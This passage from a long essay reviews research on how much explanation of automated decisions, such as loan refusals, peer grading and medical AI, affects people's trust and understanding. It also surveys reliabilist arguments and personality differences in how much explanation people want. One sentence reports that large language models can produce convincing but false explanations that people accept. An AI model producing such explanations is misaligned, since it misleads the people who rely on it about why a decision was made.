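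The result is weaker than its later fame suggests. Kizilcec analysed 103 learners, and the published averages and test results imply that only about 14 disappointed learners saw the high-transparency message. The main tests compare disappointed learners with the others at each level, so they do not directly test whether disappointed learners trusted the system less with the high message than with the medium one. The gap in trust also closed at the medium level partly because the other learners' average trust was lower there, though Kizilcec treats their trust as unchanged.

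It is also unclear why the high message earned less trust than the medium one. Learners who got it reported understanding the grading less well than those who got the medium message, so it may have confused them. Since understanding was one of the four questions, confusion would lower the trust score directly. The other possibility, which Kizilcec also raises, is that the raw grades drew attention back to the disappointing result. For example, if a learner's peers gave her 9, 8 and 4 and the algorithm settled on 6, the high message would show her that one peer had given her a 9, whereas the medium message would tell her that the system corrects for unfair graders.

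On the first reading, disappointed learners need a clearer version of the same information. On the second, clarity would make things worse.

Experiments on what people prefer to read give somewhat different results. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with a system that draws logical conclusions about events, such as that a ship is fishing illegally, and can print every step of its reasoning. They wrote rules for shortening the printout. One removed restated facts and trivial logical steps, another removed the general principles that connect the facts to the conclusion, and a third removed background knowledge. They then asked people to compare shorter and longer versions, and analysed the answers of 111 participants.

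People mostly preferred the longer version. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, they rated it higher on all five questions, about understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. But the full printout did no better than the version without restatements, and 65 percent of the people who compared the two said they learned nothing more from the full one. Background knowledge helped in some cases but not others. Readers of a thunderstorm asthma forecast wanted to know about the humidity, but people forecasting a heatwave don't need an explanation that 35 degrees is more than 25.

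The general principles were more useful. One of five defence experts who did a separate version of the study pointed out that the conclusion made no sense without the technical definition of illegal fishing activities, which doesn't require any fish. Blom and colleagues measured only which explanations people liked, so the study can't show that people would have made better decisions with the longer versions. They also used a lenient standard of statistical significance.

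Psychologists have found that people prefer shorter explanations in some cases, as Miller says they do in everyday life, and longer ones in others. Blom and colleagues describe work by Tania Lombrozo in which people diagnosing imaginary alien diseases generally favoured the explanation with fewer causes, unless they learned that the more complicated one was more probable. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people want an explanation to be about as complicated as the event. If so, an applicant who thinks his finances are complicated may distrust a one-line refusal because it seems too simple for the decision, even if it is true.

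### Transparent models and missed errors

Seeing all of a system's workings can also make people worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either how much money it added for each feature or only its answer. The models gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

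In the first experiment, people who could see inside the two-feature model were better at guessing its estimates. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups, and people who could see inside the eight-feature model did worst. But seeing inside the two-feature model did not lead people to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

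The last apartment tested whether people would catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model badly overvalued it because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see inside the model were shown this figure, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the model's answer. The second experiment found the same result with lower prices.

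The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimate before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but not for people who also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the numbers on the screen kept people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

This result only partly supports the case for a moderate amount of explanation. In the fourth experiment, people given the eight coefficients and a warning had more information than people given the coefficients alone, and did better because they knew from the warning where to look. A loan officer might likewise find the sentence "This applicant's income is far outside the usual range" more useful than a page of weights.

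Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mostly measured reliance, but they also asked people how confident they were in the model. In the first experiment, people who saw inside the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence than those who saw only the eight-feature model's answer (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). This difference did not appear in the second experiment, and the people who saw inside the two-feature model did not follow it more in either experiment.

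### When people understand more and trust no more

Both views assume that explanation affects trust, and disagree about the amount. Some results cast doubt on that assumption. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 people an algorithm that sorts applicants to a master's programme into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group got only a list of the attributes the algorithm considers. The others each got one of four explanations. Half of these explanations showed the algorithm's calculation as a bar chart, and half let the user change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed.

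The researchers tested understanding with 12 questions and hid the names of some attributes so that people couldn't answer from common sense. The control group got between four and five right on average. People who could change the details got about two more right than people who saw a static display, and seeing the calculation added about one more correct answer. The group that had both did best, with almost three more correct answers than the control group. Yet trust, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire, did not differ significantly among the five groups.

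With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The largest difference in trust from the control group was 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about half a point, so a gain of 0.7 points is still compatible with the data. But people's comments give a better reason to take the result seriously. Some participants were uneasy about a machine making the final decision at all. Others thought it would miss exceptional cases, or wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. Explaining more clearly how the algorithm weighs test scores doesn't answer any of these objections, and may confirm some of them.

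In the same study, the bar chart improved people's test scores but not their ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. If trust depends on *feeling* informed, as the results of Schoeffer and colleagues suggest, an explanation that teaches people a lot but leaves them feeling ignorant may not increase their trust.

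Understanding also took time. People who could experiment with the applicants' details spent nearly five minutes longer on the task. A bank officer with forty files probably wouldn't spend an extra five minutes on each one, but it might be worth doing so once to learn how the system generally behaves.

A more recent experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), compared short and detailed explanations of the data a system had learned from. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently produce better criticism than people who got a summary. People who could open the same detail step by step took in much more than those who read the summary, and reported about the same mental effort. Because they could stop when they had what they wanted, the total amount of information available is a poor measure of what each person read. Users still preferred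 the summaries because they felt comfortable with them.

### The average across studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) gives the broadest estimate of how explainability relates to trust. Across 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, the average correlation between the two was 0.196, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper calls this moderate, though by the usual convention it is closer to small. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

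The 95 percent confidence interval is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, but it describes how precisely the researchers know the *average*. It says little about how much the studies differ from one another. A rough estimate of that comes from comparing two ways of calculating the average. One assumes that all the studies measure the same underlying correlation, and gives an interval of 0.194 to 0.214. The other lets the correlation vary from study to study, and gives the interval above, which is more than twice as wide. The standard errors are about 0.0051 and 0.0112. If the 90 studies were all about the same size, the correlations would have a standard deviation of

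√(90 × (0.0112² − 0.0051²)) ≈ 0.09.

Most of them would then lie between roughly 0 and 0.4, so explainability may be almost unrelated to trust in some settings and twice as strongly related as the average in others.

A correlation of this kind can't show how much explanation is best. If trust rises with the first few pieces of information and falls with the next few, a linear correlation will be weak or zero. The studies also measured trust in different ways, sixty with questionnaires and thirty with methods such as interviews and observation. The review concentrates on systems other than generative AI, so it is a poor guide to chatbots that write fluent reasons for their own answers.

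Atf and Lewis also describe a tool that researchers in Vienna developed with local residents to show people their carbon footprint. It includes a detailed account of the data, the calculations and their limits. The residents appreciated the account, but it made little difference to their experience of the tool or their willingness to use it. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it and no company stood to profit, so a bank can't earn the same kind of trust by writing a better letter.

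### What divides the two views

Much of the disagreement is about what "more" means. The longer explanations that worked usually answered a question the reader had. Participants in the loan study who saw only the list of factors asked how the factors counted, and the ranking partly answered them. People who read about illegal fishing needed the definition, but the restated facts in that study added only length. Supporters of fuller explanation and supporters of a moderate amount could therefore agree to answer the applicant's question, give every relevant reason, and cut everything else. They can't assume that readers will ignore irrelevant detail, because it raised trust in some experiments.

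People still disagree about whether to show information that is relevant but unwelcome. The raw peer grades in Kizilcec's experiment were relevant, because a learner can't check the adjustment without them. If the only aim is to keep her trust, the course should hide them. Atf and Lewis discuss the distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives them everything relevant and lets them decide. By the second standard, a fall in trust is bad only if the system deserved that trust. The grading system may have deserved it, since earlier research had found that such algorithms make peer grades more accurate. But nobody checked whether the learners who lost trust had received fair grades.

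Schoeffer and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle this, in which people receive equally full explanations of a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one. If explanation works as it should, more explanation would make people feel better informed about both systems and lower their trust in the untrustworthy one. The experiments with apartment prices come closest to such a test. In those, people who could see the model's faulty reasoning were, if anything, slower to abandon the model.

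The two views also rest on evidence from people in different positions. Participants in the loan study read about strangers being refused loans, and had no hopes of their own for the outcome. The learners in Kizilcec's study had estimated the grade they deserved. Too few of them received a higher peer grade than they had given themselves for Kizilcec to tell whether people who do better than they expected also want to know why.

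Averaging across people with different expectations can also hide an effect. Between the low and the medium message, trust rose by 0.70 points among disappointed learners and fell by 0.48 among the others. If the two groups were the same size, average trust would rise by only 0.11. A researcher who hadn't asked learners what grade they expected would then conclude that explaining the procedure made almost no difference.

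## The view that a proven record can replace explanation

People rely on many things they can't explain. Few patients know how their medicine works, and few doctors could fully explain how an MRI scanner produces a picture. Some philosophers think people can rely on automated systems in the same way. In their view, a loan officer may follow a system with little or no explanation if it has done well in proper tests, so how much to explain matters less than it seems. Much of their effort goes into deciding what counts as a good record, and they don't think that having worked so far is enough.

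### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had seen that the drug helped. Aristotle noticed that healers with experience but no theory often do better than people who know only the theory.

Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A patient who asked for reasons would have heard this plausible theory, but clinical trials later showed that it was false.

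Supporters of this view accept that explanation works well where people understand the causes almost completely, as when a structural engineer explains why a bridge will stand. People rarely understand causes that well in medicine or lending. No theory of why borrowers default, for example, compares with the theory of how a bridge carries loads. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, tests are a better basis for confidence than explanations. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because its staff can understand it will miss more diagnoses.

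Human experts may not be much easier to understand than automated systems. Doctors can give reasons for a judgement afterwards, but those reasons may not be what led them to it. Alex John London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them.

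Critics point to a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. Researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of the network reply that its prediction was right, since asthmatics who got intensive care did have a lower death rate. Using it to decide who needs care would have been a mistake, they say, because that is a different task. They want regulators to approve systems for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials comparing them with ordinary care.

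This rebuts the claim that the network was wrong, but the network's accuracy did not show that it was dangerous. To discover the danger, someone had to examine how asthma affected its predictions or run a trial that put asthmatic patients at risk.

A system's benefit to patients depends on its accuracy, but also on whether doctors interpret its output correctly and patients accept it. A slightly less accurate system could therefore do more good if doctors understand it better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations, which another program constructs after the fact, can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Someone who thinks a proven record is enough can accept this and ask for a trial that tests clinicians and the AI together.

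### What makes a system reliable

*Reliabilism* is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light even if they know nothing about the retina. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medical AI, using the example of an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this view, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

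Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a system is reliable, which Durán and Jongsma adopt:

- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: they check whether a result depends on the core of the model or on some poor simplification in it.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*: they look at how the same methods of design and coding have fared before.
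- *Expert knowledge*: people who know the field judge the system and its results.

For the home loan system, the bank might compare predicted defaults with real ones, check that changing an arbitrary setting doesn't reverse the recommendations, find out how similar models have done at other lenders, and ask experienced loan officers to review the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations alone can't justify trust. A common way to explain a black box is to build a second program that shows which variables led to the output. But the user then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly, and its charts don't provide one. This objection is fair, though developers can at least measure how often the two programs agree. It is a weak objection to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a points score. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency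 as a further sign of reliability, and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their theory doesn't require it.

High accuracy isn't enough for people who hold this view. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals in over 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had no scientific basis for inferring criminality from the distance between someone's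 eyes. He wants evidence that a system performs well technically, that it has a sound connection with the relevant science, and that other people have debated and replicated the work.

These requirements make the view more plausible but bring it closer to its rivals. Somebody has to know what features the face classifier uses in order to reject it, and an account of those features is a global explanation. Computational reliabilism lets specialists examine that explanation on everyone's behalf, so the applicant has to trust the specialists.

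Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first, but the system's record can't show which of them is right.

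### When explaining takes too long

People may also have to rely on trust because an explanation would take too long to find. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explaining as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, and the listener shares K of them. The explainer tries one concept after another until they reach one that the listener shares, then connects it to whatever needs explaining. Even if every concept connects directly to every other, the expected number of tries is

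N / (K + 1).

With 300 concepts, of which the listener shares nine, this comes to 30 tries. If the listener shares only two, it comes to 100.

Each try takes time, and each failure suggests that the two people have less in common than they hoped. If they start with no idea how much they share, the first try has a one in two chance of success, the second about one in three, and the third about one in four. Suppose that success is worth 10 and the time spent on each try is worth 3. The first try is worth 5 on average, the second about 3.3, and the third only 2.5. They should therefore give up after two failures, even though they may still share a concept that would have worked.

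Truong and colleagues show that an explanation can fail even when the explainer and the listener share enough knowledge, are honest and both want it to succeed. In one of their examples, an engineer could explain a medical system built from many decision trees by comparing it to asking for several second opinions, but an engineer who starts with the mathematics may run out of time before thinking of that comparison.

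The listener must then reject the system's output or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who merely trust a result can't adapt it or teach it to others. They also warn that people may trust the wrong systems. Large language models can produce convincing but false explanations, and people who accept them may ask for fewer explanations later. The paper recommends that AI systems build independently verified records in particular fields, much as calculators have earned trust by giving correct answers.

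The model gives a good reason to stop explaining, but no reason to think the system deserves trust. The reason to stop is also weaker for some decisions than others, because the search gets harder as the explainer's knowledge grows. A bank that bases a home loan decision on only eleven factors can hardly claim that it lacks the time to explain the decision.

### What people choose when they can't have both

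In 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members of the public, who heard expert witnesses and discussed the question for five days. They chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert and explained its decisions fully. System B matched an expert and gave a partial explanation (which factors mattered, but not how). System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

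| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy because they doubted that there is always one best person for a job, and they wanted applicants to learn how to do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help offenders change, and they worried about biased data.

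One group compared the kidney match to winning the lottery, where people need to know only that they have won. That comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient the system passed over might well want to know why, as might a refused loan applicant.

The medical and non-medical votes aren't strictly comparable, because the witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. The organisers also told jurors how accurate each system was, so the jurors never had to decide whether to believe a company's figures. As van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no need to choose between accuracy and explanation.

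Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, studied how much people value explanation from AI in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. People valued explanation when it didn't require giving up accuracy, especially if the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. In two later studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. In the larger study, these two effects were tiny (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations).

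The average preference for accuracy was also modest. Judging by the published test results, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many participants probably leaned towards explanation. The question may have favoured accuracy, because the most explainable option was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which few people would want. Nussberger and colleagues also mention that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

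In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1. The survey shows that people care about performance and outside checks. It doesn't show how they would trade either for an explanation, because explanations weren't an option.

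Other patients put explanation first. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability accounted for 26.6 percent of people's preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6 percent. Such percentages depend on the options offered, since accuracy will seem unimportant if all the systems are about equally accurate. All these studies also used hypothetical choices. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, warns that such choices may not match what people do in real life, and that people may simplify trade-offs to get through the task.

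### From the average to the single case

If a lender's system is right in 95 percent of 10,000 decisions, 500 people receive a wrong decision, and they can't tell from the record that theirs was wrong.

The system may be right about 95 percent of all applicants but a different percentage of those it refuses. Suppose 7,000 of the applicants would repay and 3,000 would not, and the system wrongly refuses 350 people and wrongly approves 150. About 11 percent of its 3,200 refusals are then wrong, more than twice the overall error rate. Errors can also be concentrated in one group. If 200 of the 500 mistakes concern a group of 500 applicants with irregular incomes, the system is wrong about 40 percent of that group and only 3 percent of everyone else.

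A reliabilist can reply that the bank should keep better records, with separate error rates for refusals and for different kinds of applicant. This would help, but smaller groups have fewer past cases to learn from, and an error rate can't reveal which man's file contains somebody else's debt. If the bank's letter mentions the debt, he can spot the mistake himself because, unlike the bank, he knows the debt isn't his.

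The reliabilist can also point out that making a system explainable may reduce its accuracy. If a more explainable system were right only 92 percent of the time, 800 people would get a wrong decision. To match the first system, applicants and staff would have to find and correct 300 of those mistakes without overturning any correct decisions. The experiment by Belton and colleagues gives some reason to doubt they would, since people who saw more of the algorithm's logic judged its decisions slightly less accurately. But the bank can tell an applicant what data it holds about him without changing the model.

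Conditions can also change after testing. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, succeeded in the US, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Durán accepts that a system can be reliable in one place but not in another, and that a system is no longer reliable if it keeps failing. The remedy is to test each system where people will use it and to keep testing.

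For a lender, this is slow and incomplete. Borrowers may take years to default, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records would not show that the 350 refusals in the example were wrong. The bank could estimate the number of wrongful refusals by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

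An applicant who is wrongly refused still gains nothing from the other 9,500 decisions. The reliabilist can answer that the more accurate system gave the applicant the best chance of a correct decision at the time of applying. This is a good reason for the bank to use the system, and also for an officer to rely on it, because the officer's results over thousands of files will be close to the average.

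The applicant has only one decision and has to work out whether to accept it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a recent restatement of computational reliabilism, holds that a system's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use its output, meaning reasons that further information can overturn. An applicant who receives only a refusal and an accuracy figure is unlikely to find such information. So even a reliabilist has reason to tell him enough to check whether his case is one of the 500.

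## The view that each person has their own threshold

A fourth view is that no single amount of explanation suits people in general, because people differ in how much causal detail satisfies them. The three views so far all look for such an amount, even if it is close to zero. Whatever length of letter the bank chooses, some applicants will want more detail and others less. The best-known evidence for this view comes from research on shopping.

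### Explanation fiends and foes

In *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) studied how people react to explanations of new products and described two kinds of consumer. *Explanation fiends* want to know how a product works and are dissatisfied with a superficial account. *Explanation foes* feel they understand a product less when the explanation is detailed, and they also like the product less.

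The products were unusual consumer goods, such as a self-watering plant system, touchscreen gloves and an eraser for marks on walls. The University of Colorado Boulder's press release *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, says new CU-Brown University study* (2012) gives the example of a tinted food wrapper. In the simple description, the wrapper's white colouring protects food from the light that makes it spoil. In the detailed one, light makes atoms in the tint oscillate, so that they absorb the energy and reflect it back before it can break the bonds between amino acids in the food. Foes thought they understood the wrapper well, and rated it highly, after the simple description, while fiends did so after the detailed one.

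The researchers told the two groups apart with the *cognitive reflection test*, three short problems that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. People who gave the first answer that came to mind tended to be foes, and people who stopped to check tended to be fiends.

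Foes were more common, which is unsurprising because the test is hard. When Shane Frederick introduced it in 2005, a third of his roughly 3,400 participants got every question wrong and only 17 percent got all three right. The test also has only three questions, and so only four possible scores, which means it can't show that people fall into two distinct types. They may well be spread between the extremes.

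Fernbach and colleagues suggest that detail puts foes off because it destroys their illusion of understanding. People often believe they understand how something works, such as a zip, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and people with low reflection scores are more prone to it. In another part of the research, after participants had to explain a product themselves, foes felt they understood it less and were willing to pay less for it. Fiends, who had initially been more modest about their understanding, were willing to pay more.

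An applicant who is refused a loan might read "Your credit score is too low" and feel that he understands why. If he then read two pages on how the bank calculates the score, he might feel that he doesn't understand, even though he would know more.

The word "threshold" describes only part of this. A person with a low threshold would stop reading early but wouldn't mind if the text went on. Detail made foes feel they understood less. In the stopping model, that loss of confidence should widen the gap between their confidence and their threshold, and make them read more. Instead they rated the product lower, perhaps because a shopper can always buy something else. A refused applicant can't dismiss the refusal so easily, so he may react differently.

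### Other readings of the experiments

The detailed description of the food wrapper is also harder to read. Readers who remember what amino acids are have an advantage, and they may also tend to score higher on the reflection test. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reports a correlation of 0.62 between intelligence and scores on a seven-question version, which means the two measures share about 38% of their variation. Some foes may therefore be readers who couldn't follow the chemistry but would have been happy with an equally detailed account in plainer words.

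There is a good reply on behalf of the test. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, show that it predicts many beliefs, preferences and judgments better than ordinary maths tests do, and that questions without any maths can measure the same trait. One such question, which appears in *Cross-sectional associations between psychological traits, and HPV vaccine uptake and intentions*, asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. (The answer is second.)

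Even if the test measures reflection, a low score isn't necessarily a failing. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor performance may come from rational processes. For instance, someone might reasonably decide that a puzzle in an online survey isn't worth more thought.

The results of the experiment in which people explained products themselves are harder to attribute to difficult vocabulary, since participants chose their own words. But people who know little science will also find explaining harder, so the experiment doesn't fully separate style from knowledge.

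Other research makes a majority of foes surprising. In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, Müller (2026) cites several studies in which people preferred explanations with more mechanistic detail, with Fernbach's less reflective consumers as an exception. Müller also describes a finding that suggests another reason for disliking detail: when people see extra steps between a cause and its effect, they may take the connection to be less direct, and so weaker or less certain. A shopper could downgrade the wrapper for this reason without ever having had an illusion about it. Similarly, a loan applicant might read that a long term raises the total interest, which raises the risk of arrears, which raises the risk of default, and find each step plausible but the whole chain less convincing than "The term is too long."

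People may differ in the kind of explanation they accept as well as the amount. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) point to evidence that people who are less reflective or under time pressure more often accept explanations that give a purpose. If a bank writes that it refuses certain loans to protect customers from debt, it gives a purpose but does not explain how its system reached the decision. Some readers may find this sufficient, even though it would not help them find a mistake in their files.

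### How the idea reached AI research

In their 2019 review for DARPA, Mueller and colleagues list hypotheses from psychology that might apply to explainable AI. One is that people differ in their "satisfaction threshold". Some people, they write, are satisfied with simple explanations that mention few causes, and others are more deliberative. They cite Fernbach and colleagues for the second group.

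They didn't test the hypothesis on AI systems. They also warn that most of the psychological research used either college students solving simplified problems or schoolchildren, and that researchers too readily generalise from such tasks to complex computer systems.

Two further claims on the list suggest that a threshold may not be a fixed property of a person. One is that people tend to prefer a complex explanation to a simple one when they can compare the two. An officer who is content with one line may become dissatisfied after learning that a colleague gets a page. The other is that cultures differ in whether they prefer simple or complex explanations.

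Findings about food wrappers are weak evidence about loan decisions. Fernbach and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood a product and how much they would pay for it. A loan officer has to find out whether a recommendation is wrong, and the experiments don't show that explanation fiends would be any better at this than explanation foes.

### Five decision-making styles

If people differ in how much explanation they want, it may be because they differ in how they make decisions generally. Scott and Bruce's 1995 questionnaire, one of the main ones psychologists use to study this, distinguishes five decision-making styles. The definitions in the second column below follow UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, a reference page from a Canadian business school. The third column is an inference about loan officers, since Scott and Bruce were writing about decisions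 in general.

| Style | What the person tends to do | Likely response to a one-line reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Search thoroughly and weigh alternatives logically | Ask for more and check it against the file |
| Intuitive | Rely on hunches and feelings | Accept it if it fits a first impression |
| Dependent | Look to other people for advice and direction | Ask a colleague what they think |
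| Avoidant | Postpone decisions | Ask for more and put the file aside |
| Spontaneous | Decide immediately | Accept or reject it on the spot |

Three of the styles fit easily into the stopping model. Rational officers want high confidence before they act. Spontaneous officers strongly dislike each extra minute of delay. Intuitive officers depend mostly on their starting confidence, because they give stated reasons little weight.

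Officers with a dependent style may want as much confidence as anyone, but they get it from other people. They find a senior lender's opinion more informative than another page about the model. If they are still unsure, sending them more detail may achieve nothing, when an endorsement from somebody they trust would be enough. The same is true of an applicant who shows the bank's letter to his brother-in-law before deciding what to think of it.

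The avoidant style doesn't fit the model, which assumes that people want to reach a decision. An officer who wants to put off a decision can do so by asking for information, and no answer will satisfy them. To an observer, this officer looks just like one with the rational style.

Scott and Bruce set out to measure four styles and found the spontaneous one while analysing their data. It is not clearly separate from the intuitive style, because Delaney, Strough and colleagues cite several studies in which people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. They also point out that the common theory that people think in two ways, deliberately and intuitively, doesn't include the dependent and avoidant styles. An account like Fernbach's, which sorts people only into those who reflect and those who don't, would therefore miss both.

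### Maximisers and people who like to think

In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues turned Simon's idea of satisficing into a personality trait. They called people who settle for a good enough option *satisficers* and people who keep looking for the best *maximisers*. Their questionnaire has 13 statements, including one about trying other radio stations in the car even when the current one is fine.

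Maximisers search among options, so they may not be as unhappy with a one-line reason as one would expect. A maximiser who is refused a loan may apply to five other banks without asking the first why it turned him down. Searching for options and searching for reasons may still be related to some extent. *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior* cites research in which people with high reflection scores were more likely to search for additional loan offers.

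Later researchers found that the questionnaire measures at least three things: high standards, a habit of searching for alternatives, and difficulty in deciding. These affect different terms of the stopping model. High standards raise the confidence a person wants. A habit of searching suggests that searching takes the person little effort. People who find it difficult to decide may feel unsure no matter what they read.

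Economists have also described satisficing in terms close to the sufficiency threshold. In *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a person deliberates until they reach a target level of confidence that they have picked the right option. This target can fall as they deliberate, because deliberation takes time. On this account, maximisers might be people who start with a higher target, or people whose target falls more slowly. Those with a higher starting target would ask for a lot of explanation immediately, while those whose target falls slowly would keep writing to the bank for an explanation after three stock replies.

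Questionnaires measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems." Reading an explanation takes less effort for people who agree, and they may even enjoy it. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) predicted that people with different levels of the trait would respond differently to AI explanations because explanations add information to process. Other researchers have since tested the trait in this setting, including in the maze experiments.

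The trait doesn't clearly predict how people will react to an incomplete explanation. Someone who enjoys thinking may ask for the missing parts, or may enjoy working them out. For example, an officer who gets only a list of factors could calculate how the shorter term changes the monthly payment. Someone who enjoys thinking may also trust their hunches. *Cross-sectional associations between psychological traits, and HPV vaccine uptake and intentions* mentions earlier research that found the two to be independent, so the same officer could score high on both.

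### Two kinds of discomfort with gaps

*Need for cognitive closure* is the desire for a definite answer and an end to ambiguity. Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published the standard questionnaire in 1994. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) lists its five parts: a preference for order, a preference for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity, and closed-mindedness.

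Answers to all parts of the scale count towards the same total score, but the parts lead to opposite predictions about explanations. People who agree that they don't like uncertain situations should find a vague refusal unpleasant and ask for more. People who agree that they feel relieved once they have decided, or that they don't usually consult many opinions, should accept the first reason they are given and stop asking.

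Kruglanski and Webster's own theory helps to resolve this. They describe a tendency to *seize* on an early answer before making up one's mind, and a tendency to *freeze* on that answer afterwards. In experiments that Kruglanski, Webster and Klem published in 1993, pairs of people discussed a legal case. People with a high need for closure were harder to persuade than others if they had enough information to form an opinion beforehand, and easier to persuade if they hadn't. An officer with this trait might therefore accept the system's one-line reason on an unfamiliar application but reject a full page of reasons on one they had already judged.

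In the stopping model, need for closure seems to have two opposing effects on how much explanation people read. People with the trait want secure knowledge, so their threshold is high. But they also find each further minute of doubt unpleasant, which adds to the burden of reading. In the earlier example, one piece of explanation was worth 0.08 to an officer who started at 0.70. If the discomfort of not knowing raised the burden of checking it from 0.06 to 0.12, the officer would do better not to read it.

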